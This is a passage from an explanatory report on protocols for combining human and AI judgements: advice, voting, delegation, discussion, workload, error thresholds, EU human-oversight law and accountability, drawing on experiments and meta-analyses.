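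A situation that changes during the task causes a different problem. Suppose a patient's blood pressure falls while staff are deciding on a drug. A doctor who judged the case at 10:00 and another who judged it at 10:20 may disagree because the patient got worse, yet voting would mean treating one of them as mistaken. Advice from 10:00 would also be out of date by 10:20. If the hospital delegates the case to the AI and the AI fails, the doctor who takes over may not know what has happened since the start. Irons and colleagues call this an "out-of-the-loop error". They report that automating information gathering can improve people's grasp of a situation, but automating the decision weakens it. Someone therefore has to keep following the case, and an AI can help them by supplying current facts.

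Working with an AI teammate throughout is another way to stay in contact, but it can have drawbacks. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), teams with a supposed AI member did worse than all-human teams, and the gap widened as the task got harder. A human expert was secretly controlling the AI, so lack of skill probably wasn't the cause. People may have treated a partner they believed to be a machine differently, or the expert may have been less free to communicate than an ordinary teammate.

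### What counting complexity reveals

Salimzadeh and colleagues turned Wood's account into a way to measure a task's complexity by counting. In one of their examples, a person predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, sees an AI's prediction and then makes a final decision. They count eight pieces of information (seven facts about the defendant, plus the AI's prediction), three steps and no change during the task. An explanation of the prediction would add one or two pieces of information. Advice therefore makes the person's task more complex, whereas the first reader in a tie-break vote has only the original case to consider.

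The tasks in the survey averaged 6.9 pieces of information. About 95% scored between 0 and 2 for change, and most of the change came from letting people choose whether and when to see the AI's advice, which varies the number of steps. Experiments on advice therefore provide little evidence about situations that change on their own.

The method measures dependence poorly because it counts each additional case as another step. An experiment with 50 separate bail decisions therefore received the highest score for coordinative complexity, excluding outliers, even though none of the decisions depended on the others.

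### When each side holds half the answer

Some tasks need an exchange between the person and the AI because neither has enough information alone. Suppose a technician must judge whether a spare part will fit a broken machine. The part fits only if both are the same type, A or B. The technician can see the machine's type, and the AI has the part's type from the warehouse records. The two types are equally common among machines and parts, and the type of one gives no clue to the type of the other.

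| Machine (technician knows) | Spare part (AI knows) | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | Fits |
| A | B | Doesn't fit |
| B | A | Doesn't fit |
| B | B | Fits |

The technician and the AI can only guess, because neither fact helps alone, as with the two coin tosses in the theory of agreement. A majority vote is no better than a guess, even if 14 more technicians look at the machine and vote. Weighted voting doesn't help either, since the best weight for a judge who is right half the time is ln(0.5/0.5), or zero. Averaging two estimates of 50% gives 50%, and delegating the decision only changes who guesses.

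Once the AI sends one message, "the spare part is type A", the technician is right every time. Advice that contains only an answer ("it fits") doesn't help, and neither does an hour of discussion in which no one mentions a type. The technician and the AI could agree beforehand that a vote for "fits" means type A, but their votes would then be coded messages about the part's type.

Real cases usually fall between this example and one in which both sides know everything. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) presents a framework for measuring how much useful information one side has that the other does not use. A designer could use this measure to decide which facts the two sides should exchange.

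### When both sides see the same evidence

The opposite case is a person and an AI who draw on much the same evidence, so that the AI's answer adds little. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who combines both views without allowing for the overlap. The model uses precision, which is 1 divided by the average squared error, so more precise evidence leads to smaller errors. Let τ₀ be the precision of what both sides know at the start, τH the precision that the person's evidence adds, and τA the precision that the AI's evidence adds. The average squared errors are

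person alone: 1/(τ₀ + τH)

AI alone: 1/(τ₀ + τA)

person with AI: 1/T + 2λτA/T², where T = τ₀ + τH + τA.

Here λ is the overlap between the person's and the AI's information, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). If τ₀ = 1, τH = 3 and τA = 4, the person alone has an error of 0.25 and the AI alone has an error of 0.20.

| Overlap (λ) | Error of the person with the AI |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 |
| 0.3 | 0.163 |
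| 0.6 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.250 |

When the person's evidence and the AI's don't overlap, combining their judgements halves the person's error. At an overlap of 0.6, the combination is only as good as the AI alone. At complete overlap, it is no better than the person alone, because the person has counted the same evidence twice. Someone who knew about the overlap could choose better weights and do at least as well as the AI.

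Discussion before judging can lead a human and an AI to make the same errors. If a radiologist and an AI see only the same image, neither has a new fact to offer, but each can pass on a misreading, and a vote can't cancel an error they share. Discussion still helps if one of them has overlooked a visible detail. In the debate experiment with 507 judges, people who had all read the same debate gained almost nothing from discussing it.

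An AI's predictions are more useful when its errors are negatively correlated with the person's than when the errors are independent. Byun and Wilder (2026) show in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* that negative correlation lets the person use the predictions in a way that guarantees a better expected result.

A designer therefore needs to know who holds which facts before choosing a protocol. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), on dividing research between people and AI, recommends deciding which side has relevant information that the other lacks, and when to collect independent judgements before the two communicate. The two should exchange facts if each has some the other needs, but should usually judge separately if they see the same evidence.

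### The average result in 2024

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the standard baseline for how well people and AI do together. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper expresses differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A g of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

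| Comparison | g |
|---|---|
| Combination against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| – on decision tasks | −0.27 |
| – on creation tasks | +0.19 |
| – when the person was better alone | +0.46 |
| – when the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

The last four rows compare the combination with the better of the person and the AI. The gain on creation tasks could be due to chance because it rests on only 34 results, but the difference between creation and decision tasks is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creating something often requires both insight from people and routine filling-in, which the AI does well. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made a complete decision, and the person then usually had the final say. In Wood's terms, the creation tasks may have had parts that the person and the AI could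 divide between them.

The largest difference came from whether people or the AI performed better alone. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues cite, the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds in photographs. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On the birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

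The formula for advice suggests another reason. If errors are independent, people had to accept right advice 1.6 times as often as wrong advice to beat their own score on the birds. To beat the AI on the reviews, they had to reject wrong advice 2.2 times as often as right advice. At the rates measured in the ten datasets that compared advice with the vote, these ratios would be 1.7 and 1.2, so people would beat their own score on the birds but not the AI on the reviews. People who seldom change their minds can easily preserve their own accuracy but struggle to match a better adviser. This explains only part of the gain on the birds, because those rates would have raised the score only to 81.3%. The participants must also have been good at recognising wrong advice.

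In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the average is much better evidence about advice than about other protocols. Only three experiments gave each side separate subtasks in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues also excluded tasks that neither side can do alone, because they needed a score for each side. These include the spare-part problem and are the tasks where exchanging facts helps most.

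### What newer studies and stronger AI change

The same team's *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself automatically, finds a similar pattern. Across 1,955 results, combinations beat people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of those results included a score for the AI alone, and in these the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. This loss is larger than in 2024, but both estimates are imprecise, so the difference may be due to chance. Because most of the newer results lack a score for the AI alone, they can't show whether the person added anything to what the AI would have done alone.

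If the 2024 pattern holds, combinations should beat the better party less often as AI gets stronger, because the AI will more often be the better party. Ferrario describes a 2022 result for the limiting case, where one side does at least as well as the other on every type of case. No way of combining their errors type by type can then beat that side. In the delegation example, an AI that read clear lungs, faint shadows and scars at least as accurately as the radiologist would have no scans worth passing on.

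The limit doesn't apply when the person can give the AI information it lacks. However capable the AI becomes, it will be right about the spare part only half the time until somebody tells it the machine's type. As AI improves, people may therefore contribute less by giving a second judgement and more by supplying facts.

The 2024 result is also limited because few of the studies behind it told participants whether they were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers and found that only ten included conditions that gave the correct answer after each case. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases without such feedback.

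| | Combination against the better party (g) |
|---|---|
| Explanations with feedback | +0.30 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 |

The positive figure rests on 24 results, and its 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies varied feedback deliberately, so tasks with feedback may also have differed in other ways. Still, the result suggests that explanations are more useful on tasks where people soon find out the right answer, because they can learn which explanations accompany wrong answers. Many important decisions don't provide such quick feedback.

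### Experiments that vary complexity

Few experiments vary only the complexity of a task. Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju did so in *Dealing with Uncertainty* (2024), where 258 people planned trips under 4, 8 or 12 constraints, such as fares, travel time and traffic. Each person chose a route, saw an AI's suggestion and could then change their choice. The AI was right on two trips out of three at every level of complexity.

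| | 4 constraints | 8 constraints | 12 constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer right | 79% | 58% | 61% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 18% | 26% | 34% |
| Switched from a wrong answer to right advice | 22% | 33% | 43% |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice | 64% | 34% | 38% |

More constraints made people more willing to accept both right and wrong advice. Their stated trust in the AI hardly changed, so a questionnaire about trust would not have detected the shift. Each person planned only three trips and received wrong advice on one, so the individual rates are rough.

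Adding a second person did not remove the problem. In *When in Doubt!*, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2024) put 256 people into pairs. Each person first chose one of ten routes alone, then the pair compared their choices in a chat, received the AI's suggestion and agreed on a final answer. The researchers varied the number of constraints, and they varied uncertainty by giving some pairs exact values for things like traffic and others only ranges or probabilities.

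| | One person's first answer | Pair's final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 constraints | 76% | 79% |
| 8 constraints | 55% | 62% |
| Exact values | 87% | 91% |
| Ranges and probabilities | 45% | 51% |

The AI was again right on two trips out of three. Pairs did better than the AI on the easier versions and worse on the harder ones, which fits the 2024 meta-analysis. With uncertain information, pairs agreed with the AI only 43% of the time, although always accepting its suggestion would have made them right 67% of the time. The design exaggerates the AI's advantage, because a real route planner would also do worse if it had to guess the traffic. No pairs worked without the AI, so the gains between first and final answers may come partly from discussion.

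Both experiments varied only the number of parts, not dependence or change. The evidence is mixed even on the number of parts. In an earlier study of house-hunting cited in the 2023 survey, complexity made no difference, apparently because people got better with practice. There is also some evidence that working together helps more as tasks get harder. Salimzadeh and Gadiraju cite work by Almaatouq and colleagues on groups without AI. On complex tasks, but not on simple ones, these groups were more efficient than the best of the same number of people working separately.

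Testing all three of Wood's sources of complexity would take many cases of known complexity. For *Automated Generation of Complexity-Validated Decision Scenarios Using Large Language Models* (Doleh, Somers and Chinnam, 2026), language models wrote 4,238 decision scenarios, each meant to be simple, moderate or complex. A fixed procedure then scored the scenarios using Wood's theory and three others. The intended level explained 59% of the variation in scores. Five language models also rated a subset of the scenarios, and their ratings agreed almost perfectly.

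However, longer texts scored higher even among scenarios of the same intended level, with a correlation of 0.86, so the scores may partly measure text length. Three of the theories gave similar rankings, but a score for how many elements a person must consider together matched them only weakly, so dependence between parts may need its own measure. All the raters were language models, so it is unclear whether people would find the higher levels harder.

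### Uncertainty and uncodified knowledge

Uncertainty differs from Wood's dynamic complexity. Salimzadeh and Gadiraju explain that all the current information may be available in a changing task, whereas some of it is missing in an uncertain one. A chess position changes with every move, but both players can see the whole board. Someone planning a trip two weeks ahead has no changing information to follow yet, but still can't know what the weather will be.

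The right way to combine judgements depends on whether anyone can find the missing information. If a patient's old scan is in another hospital's archive, an AI that fetches it helps more than another opinion on the new scan. If nobody can know the answer yet, discussion can't supply it and may only persuade everyone to adopt the same guess. Collecting estimates independently and combining them afterwards at least preserves the different guesses.

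Irons and colleagues cite researchers who think greater uncertainty strengthens the case for keeping a person involved, because experts can fall back on experience, intuition and rules of thumb. The trip experiments offer little support for this, since uncertain information cut people's unaided accuracy from 87% to 45%. But the participants were not professional planners, and the experimenters had fixed the AI's accuracy.

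Uncodified knowledge is what experts know from experience but haven't written down and may be unable to explain. A nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before any measurement shows it. Irons and colleagues note that rule-based systems handle such knowledge poorly because nobody can state the rules. Models that learn from examples, as the skin-cancer networks did, are less limited by this, but they still can't use an impression that isn't reflected in their data.

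Uncodified knowledge also limits the solution to the spare-part problem. The technician could just as well have told the AI the machine's type, but the nurse may be unable to put the impression into words. In that case the AI should give its facts to the nurse, who can combine them with the impression and decide. This is a reason to have the AI advise and a human decide, even when the AI is the better judge of the recorded information.

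But people don't automatically make good use of what they alone know. In *Toward supporting perceptual complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (2023), researchers prompted people to consider relevant facts that the AI model lacked. This changed how people combined those facts with the model's output but did not necessarily improve their predictions, and the effect varied with their expertise in the subject.

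## The effort and time each protocol asks of people

Even a protocol that suits the task may take more work than people can do. A hospital with two radiologists and 1,000 scans a week can't hold a discussion about every scan.

### Counting human judgements

The number of times a person has to record an answer is a rough measure of the work. The counts below follow from the steps that Cabitza and colleagues set out for each protocol. The last column assumes 1,000 cases on which the first person and the AI agree 68% of the time, close to the rate in the ten datasets used to compare the vote with advice.

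| Protocol | Human judgements for n cases | For 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides alone | 0 | 0 |
| AI-first advice | n | 1,000 |
| Tie-break vote | n, plus one for each disagreement | 1,320 |
| Human-first advice | 2n | 2,000 |

Delegation takes one judgement for each case that goes to a person, so the total depends on the rule.

By this count human-first advice takes the most work, but the second answer seldom takes as long as the first. Suppose a full reading takes 60 seconds, confirming an answer that matches the AI's takes 3, and rethinking one that differs takes 20. For 1,000 cases, human-first advice then takes 19.0 hours, AI-first advice 16.7 and the tie-break vote 22.0, because every tie-breaker has to read the case from the start. In the trial with 70 physicians, human-first advice took only 9% longer per case, and that difference may be due to chance.

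Explanations can cancel the time advantage of AI-first advice over the vote. The vote adds 320 case readings of 60 seconds each, an average of 19.2 seconds per case. Advice becomes slower if people read every explanation and each takes longer than that. In general, the two take equally long when the time to read an explanation equals the share of disputed cases multiplied by the time to read one case.

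Conversation takes far more time. Discussing each of the 320 disputed cases for five minutes would take 26.7 hours, more than the first reading of all 1,000. Groups use even more of people's time. In the logic-puzzle experiment, a team of four spent 12 person-minutes on each puzzle, while one person with the AI spent three.

The time lost in switching between cases is easy to overlook. If a second radiologist interrupts other work for each dispute and needs 30 seconds to refocus afterwards, 320 disputes take up another 2.7 hours. Reviewing the disputes in one sitting avoids most of this loss, but patients wait longer.

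### Measuring load

NASA-TLX combines six ratings into one score. After a task, people rate its mental demand, its physical demand, the time pressure, how badly they think they did, the effort it took and their frustration, each from 0 to 100. In the full version, they also compare the six scales in all 15 possible pairs and pick the one in each pair that added more to their load. The number of times they pick a scale is its weight in the score.

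Suppose a radiologist gives ratings of 80, 10, 70, 40, 75 and 55. The plain average, which many studies use, is 55. With weights of 5, 0, 4, 2, 3 and 1, the score is 69. Because studies may score the same ratings differently, scores are safer to compare within a study than between studies. People also fill in the questionnaire afterwards, so one score covers both a dull hour and the two frantic minutes at the end of it.

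Decision time is a more objective measure but harder to interpret. Haduong and Smith's *Raising the Stakes* (2024) found that people took 40% longer over their first decisions when their pay was at stake. Another paper with the same main title, *Raising the Stakes* (2025), found that people made diagnoses faster with AI support, but that those with more at stake took longer. Among participants with little at stake, slower decisions were associated with rejecting wrong advice more often but accepting right advice less often. Longer decision times may therefore reflect suspicion, which doesn't always improve the answer.

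### Why checking an AI can add work

Giving a job to an AI and having a person check the result saves time only if checking is much quicker than doing the job. Suppose the job takes t minutes by hand and checking the AI's version takes k. A share w of the versions turn out to be wrong, and the person then does the job after all. The average time is k + wt, which is less than t only if

k < (1 − w)t.

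If the AI is wrong one time in five and a person redoes the job whenever it is wrong, checking a ten-minute job saves time only if the check takes less than eight minutes. Checking a letter easily fits within that limit. Checking a treatment plan may take longer, because the doctor may have to go through the patient's whole history to see whether the plan fits.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper on the people who run automated factories and aircraft, cites an experiment in which a computer's help made performance worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work. More fundamentally, Bainbridge argues that when a computer is installed because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, nobody can follow each of its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.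 For people to really check a computer, it has to use methods they understand, at a speed they can follow, even if a better method exists.

*Human-Machine Social Hybrid Intelligence* (Melih, Singh and colleagues, October 2025) measured the burden of checking in a simulated chemical spill in a city, which a team had 60 minutes to contain. A full team had three human experts (an incident commander, a chemist and a logistics officer) and five AI agents. In the checking condition, the agents produced one complete plan, which the commander could only accept or reject. After a rejection, they started again. In the paper's own system, people and agents worked from the same live picture of the emergency, and software gave each task to whoever was suited to it and had time. People could overrule the software and take over any task.

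| | People only | AI agents only | Commander accepts or rejects the AI's plan | The researchers' own system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load (NASA-TLX) | 68.3 | – | 81.2 | 24.7 |
| Casualties | 185 | 240 | 113 | 32 |
| Minutes to contain a spill | 55.2 | 24.1 | 41.8 | 29.5 |
| Resources sent wrongly | 8.1% | 42.5% | 19.3% | 5.2% |

Checking was more tiring than doing everything by hand, but it also saved lives. The experts said they had all the responsibility and no control. When a second explosion occurred 28 minutes in, the agents took four minutes to write a new 25-step plan. The commander, who was busy and surprised by the change of strategy, rejected it, and the response stalled for eight minutes.

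This is weak evidence. Melih and colleagues were testing their own system, all the runs drew on the same six people, and the chart of the explosion is labelled "placeholder". A load of 24.7 is suspiciously low for managing a chemical disaster. The high load for checking is easier to believe, since it agrees with the older experiment that Bainbridge cites. But that load comes from accepting or rejecting a whole plan, and checking one small proposal at a time might be much easier.

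Coordinating tasks also takes effort. When Melih and colleagues removed the software that assigned tasks, leaving the commander to assign each one by hand, the workload under their system rose from 24.7 to 69.8, about the level of manual work. Similarly, people writing story outlines in the Human Tool experiment reported less mental effort when the AI managed the steps.

*When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) linked close oversight of AI to mental strain and slower decisions in a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers. Of those who used AI, 14% said that using or overseeing it had at some point tired them beyond their mental capacity (Axios, *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, 2026). People who supervised several agents or used several tools were most at risk, while using AI to replace routine tasks could reduce the problem. Using more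 tools did not always go with higher productivity (Fortune, 2026). The survey relies on people's own account of what tired them, so it can't show how tired they would have been without AI.

### People who only watch

A person who only watches an AI and steps in when something goes wrong makes few judgements, but the job can still be hard. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) observed that automation was creating more and more jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Bainbridge's main point is that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which is the rare, hard cases. Automation can make those cases even harder by taking away the easy parts of the job.

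Even noticing such a case is difficult. Experiments going back to the 1940s show that people can't sustain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. If an AI makes one dangerous mistake in 500 scans and a radiologist watches it at one scan a minute, the mistakes come more than eight hours apart on average. Making the radiologist keep a log doesn't solve the problem because, as Bainbridge remarks, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when they fail. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control.

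People who notice a problem still need to understand the situation before they can act. Operators of manual plants used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has only been watching may have to take over without that preparation.

The National Academies committee calls its version of this problem the automation conundrum. The more functions a system automates, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its supervisors are to know enough to take over when they have to. This is partly because people use the time they gain for other work, which is usually why the organisation bought the system.

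Periods when people do part of the work by hand can keep them engaged and lower their workload. The committee cites a 2004 experiment in which the degree of automation mainly affected people's grasp of the situation, while the share of time under automatic control mainly affected their workload. On limited evidence, letting people choose when to switch seems better than letting the system choose, because they can prepare for the change. But a person may be too busy to switch when help would be most useful.

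### Decisions under time pressure

In experiments, deadlines have a small effect on how much people rely on an AI, and that effect depends on which step of the protocol is short of time.

In the tumour-cell experiment in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), the time limit raised the weight that pathology experts gave the AI's estimate from 0.49 to 0.55. If the AI's estimate was 20 percentage points from an expert's own, this increase would move the expert's answer about 1.2 points closer to the AI's. The experts' confidence hardly changed (3.65 out of 5 without the limit, 3.63 with it).

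Relying more on AI under time pressure would be sensible if people did so mainly when its advice was good, but neither of the two studies below suggests that they do. In van Rossum (2025), a master's thesis, 74 people judged patterns resembling QR codes with AI advice that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Time pressure made them less averse to the poor advice but no more reliant on the good advice. Haduong and Smith found that a 30-second limit slightly lowered both accuracy and the appropriate use of advice.

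With human-first advice, the time people have after seeing the AI's answer matters most. *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) found that people were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to make the final decision, though they generally stuck to their first answers. The effect of having longer to study the case beforehand depended on the task. An organisation that uses human-first advice but rushes the final decision may therefore gain little from the AI.

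### Seconds, minutes or days

Bainbridge holds that a failure that unfolds within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and that engineers shouldn't build the plant if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. The US Air Force similarly uses a system in fighter aircraft that takes over the controls when a crash into the ground is imminent. It has saved several lives, according to the National Academies committee, though it may also make pilots complacent. Defence against cyberattacks may also leave too little time for a person to approve each action.

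People can still decide within seconds if the cases are small and separate. In a laboratory version of luggage screening, participants had as little as 4.5 seconds per X-ray (Rieger and Manzey, 2020). AI-first advice can work at that speed if it is a mark on the image, but people don't have time to read a paragraph of reasons. Voting is also possible if two people and the AI all judge at once. The decision then takes only as long as the slowest judgement, but 1,000 cases need 2,000 human judgements, because the second person can't wait to see whether the first person and the AI disagree.

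A person with several minutes can take over from an automatic system if they already know roughly what is going on. If learning the situation takes a quarter of an hour, they must have followed the case from the start, perhaps with an AI teammate that keeps the facts current. Well-rehearsed first responses can give them more time. Operators can also choose from a "playbook" of preset manoeuvres and let the machines carry them out, which reduced workload in studies of drone control. A few minutes is also enough for advice in either order, a short exchange about one doubtful point, or a tie-break vote if the second person is on call.

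When a decision can wait for days, any of the protocols can work, and tie-breakers can settle many disputes in one sitting. The limit is then the working hours available. If 1,000 cases arrive every week, a five-minute conversation about each would take 83 hours, or about two people's full working week. Discussing only the 50 hardest would take just over four hours.

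## Requirements beyond accuracy: error costs, accountability and skill

Two protocols can be equally accurate and take the same amount of work, yet one may miss more cancers, leave nobody accountable for mistakes or let doctors' skills decline. Such differences may give an organisation good reason to reject a more accurate protocol.

### Missed cases and false alarms

A missed cancer and a needless biopsy each count as one error when measuring accuracy, though few patients would consider them equally bad. In a tie-break vote, a hospital can choose which error to risk more often by changing how high the AI's probability must be to count as a yes.

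At a threshold of 1, the AI answers no to every case. If the first reader also says no, the case is closed. If the first reader says yes, a second reader decides, so a biopsy needs a yes from both people. At a threshold of 0, the AI answers yes to every case, and a yes from either person is enough for a biopsy. In 1986 the economists Sah and Stiglitz, who studied how organisations approve projects, called the first arrangement a hierarchy and the second a polyarchy.

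The cases in between can be worked out by applying the formula for the vote's accuracy to ill and healthy patients separately. If each reader marks a share s of ill patients as ill and the AI marks a share S, the vote finds a share s² + 2s(1−s)S of them, assuming independent errors. Replacing s and S with the shares of healthy patients whom a reader and the AI wrongly mark as ill gives the rate of false alarms.

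Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients are ill, and each reader flags 80% of the ill patients and 10% of the healthy ones. In the last column, a missed case counts 20 times as much as a false alarm.

| Threshold | AI says yes to (ill / healthy) | Missed cases | False alarms | Second readings | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (hierarchy) | 0% / 0% | 360 | 90 | 1,700 | 7,290 |
| High | 60% / 5% | 168 | 171 | 1,700 | 3,531 |
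| Middle | 85% / 10% | 88 | 252 | 1,910 | 2,012 |
| Low | 95% / 30% | 56 | 576 | 3,290 | 1,696 |
| 0 (polyarchy) | 100% / 100% | 40 | 1,710 | 8,300 | 2,510 |

With errors weighted this way, the low threshold is best. If both errors are equally bad, the high and middle thresholds nearly tie, with 339 and 340 errors. The hierarchy is the best of the five when a wrong yes is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a wrong no, which may be true of a fund that would rather pass up a good investment than buy a bad one. The polyarchy is best only if a wrong no is more than about 71 times as bad as a wrong yes, and it needs about 5,000 more second readings than the low threshold.

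When Berger and colleagues varied the threshold in their six datasets, the vote traded missed cases for false alarms, or the reverse, much as the AI alone did, though it performed worse. In every dataset, at least one threshold gave both fewer missed cases and fewer false alarms than a majority of three people. A human panel can't easily be adjusted this way, because it is hard to train people to lean consistently towards one kind of error.

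Adjusting the alert threshold cannot make up for a poor AI. The sepsis warning model that did badly in outside tests missed two thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false, according to Sánchez. Lowering its threshold would have caught more episodes but also produced more false alerts.

In an advice protocol, the threshold has less predictable effects because people also react to the absence of a warning. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI marks. On cancers that the AI had failed to mark, their median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. Still, it suggests that if a hospital raises the threshold to reduce false marks, its readers could miss cancers they would have found alone.

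### What EU law requires of human oversight

The main legal text on human oversight of AI in Europe is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. It covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include AI for recruitment, credit scoring and many medical devices. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

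- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or bring the system to a safe stop.

None of this is binding yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, credit, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, which would include most AI that reads chest scans. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to expect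 another extension, since the new dates don't depend on when the standards appear. Systems put on the market before these dates fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Article 14 doesn't prescribe a protocol or generally require a person to approve each decision, so delegation with good monitoring could be lawful. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera feed to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. A hierarchy of two people would meet the requirement, but an ordinary tie-break vote would not, because a second person looks at the case only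 if the first disagrees with the AI.

For all other systems, it is unclear how anyone would prove compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that there is still no clear standard for judging whether oversight is effective or whether an overseer recognises automation bias. Awareness of this bias may not be enough anyway. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI. Those given deliberately wrong advice on three of six cases still reasoned less accurately than those given none. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped somewhat.

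### Real power or only a signature

A person has real power over a decision if their own judgement can change it and they have the time and information to form one. By this test, having the final say in AI-first advice may give people less power than it seems to. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Twelve of the 40 test suggestions were wrong, a far higher share than in practice, but a radiologist's signature on a decision made this way is still poor evidence that they judged the case separately.

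Human-first advice gives the person the same authority and records their judgement before they see the AI's answer. A hospital can then count how often the AI changed a doctor's mind and check whether those changes were improvements.

In a tie-break vote, at least one person has always reached the final answer independently. Berger and colleagues argue that this inherently guarantees human agency and accountability. But the first reader can't overrule the AI alone, so if the second reader sides with the AI, a doctor may have to carry out a decision that they voted against. The hospital needs to settle beforehand who is accountable for such decisions, and the obvious choice is the person whose vote decided the case.

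Delegation lets people choose the rule but not decide individual cases, so whoever chose the rule should answer for its mistakes. A doctor asked to sign cases that the AI has cleared, without time to read them, would contribute no judgement. Similarly, the commander in the simulated chemical spill could veto the AI's whole plan but had little chance to assess it.

Sánchez notes that a doctor who follows a wrong AI recommendation may be liable for misdiagnosis, while one who rejects a right one may be liable for ignoring available information. According to an opinion article that Sánchez cites, the body that handles negligence claims for the English health service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. The article recommends that doctors record a reason for accepting or rejecting the AI's advice other than the fact that the AI gave it. This is easier when doctors reach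 their own answer before seeing the AI's advice, because they have a first answer to explain.

### Who takes the blame

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found that participants held a person more responsible for a team's mistake when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human. In four experiments, about 1,800 participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a harmful mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants. One member was always human, the other was either a human colleague or an AI, and the story didn't show who was at fault. Participants rated the first member's responsibility from 0 to 100, and in some versions they imagined being that person.

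| Experiment | Whom participants judged | Working with an AI | Working with a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Themselves | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2, serious harm | Someone else | 65.6 | 51.4 |
| 2, minor harm | Someone else | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3 | Themselves | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4 | Someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| 4 | Themselves | 55.6 | 45.3 |

In the second experiment, participants saw the AI as having less autonomy than a human colleague, which seems to be why they assigned more of the responsibility to the person. Participants' beliefs about whether the AI had a mind did not explain the result, nor did a feeling that AI threatened their worth at work.

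The experiments used imagined scenarios, and the researchers did not preregister their analysis. People who have actually lost a customer's money or their own job may be more willing to blame the software. If the finding holds at work, an organisation shouldn't treat an employee's willingness to accept blame as a sign that the employee had control. A protocol that records each party's answer separately removes much of the ambiguity that the experiments relied on, because anyone can look up who got the case wrong.

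### Sharing control on critical tasks

Most people who use a chatbot at work have no set protocol and decide for themselves how much control to keep. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, studied 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's Claude from April and May 2026. To protect users' privacy, an AI system classified the conversations and the researchers saw only totals. In 72% of the conversations the person led and the AI assisted, and in 18% the AI worked with little or no human input. That share was much higher for making presentation slides (59%) than for giving personal medical guidance (5%).

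The system also sorted conversations by how much harm a mistake could do and how hard it would be to undo. Of those it could rate, 44% involved consequential tasks and 12% involved high-stakes ones, such as contracts and regulatory filings. People generally kept more control as the stakes rose. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns on the most trivial tasks and 12.4 on high-stakes ones, and the share in which people used the AI's output unchanged fell from 21% to 13%.

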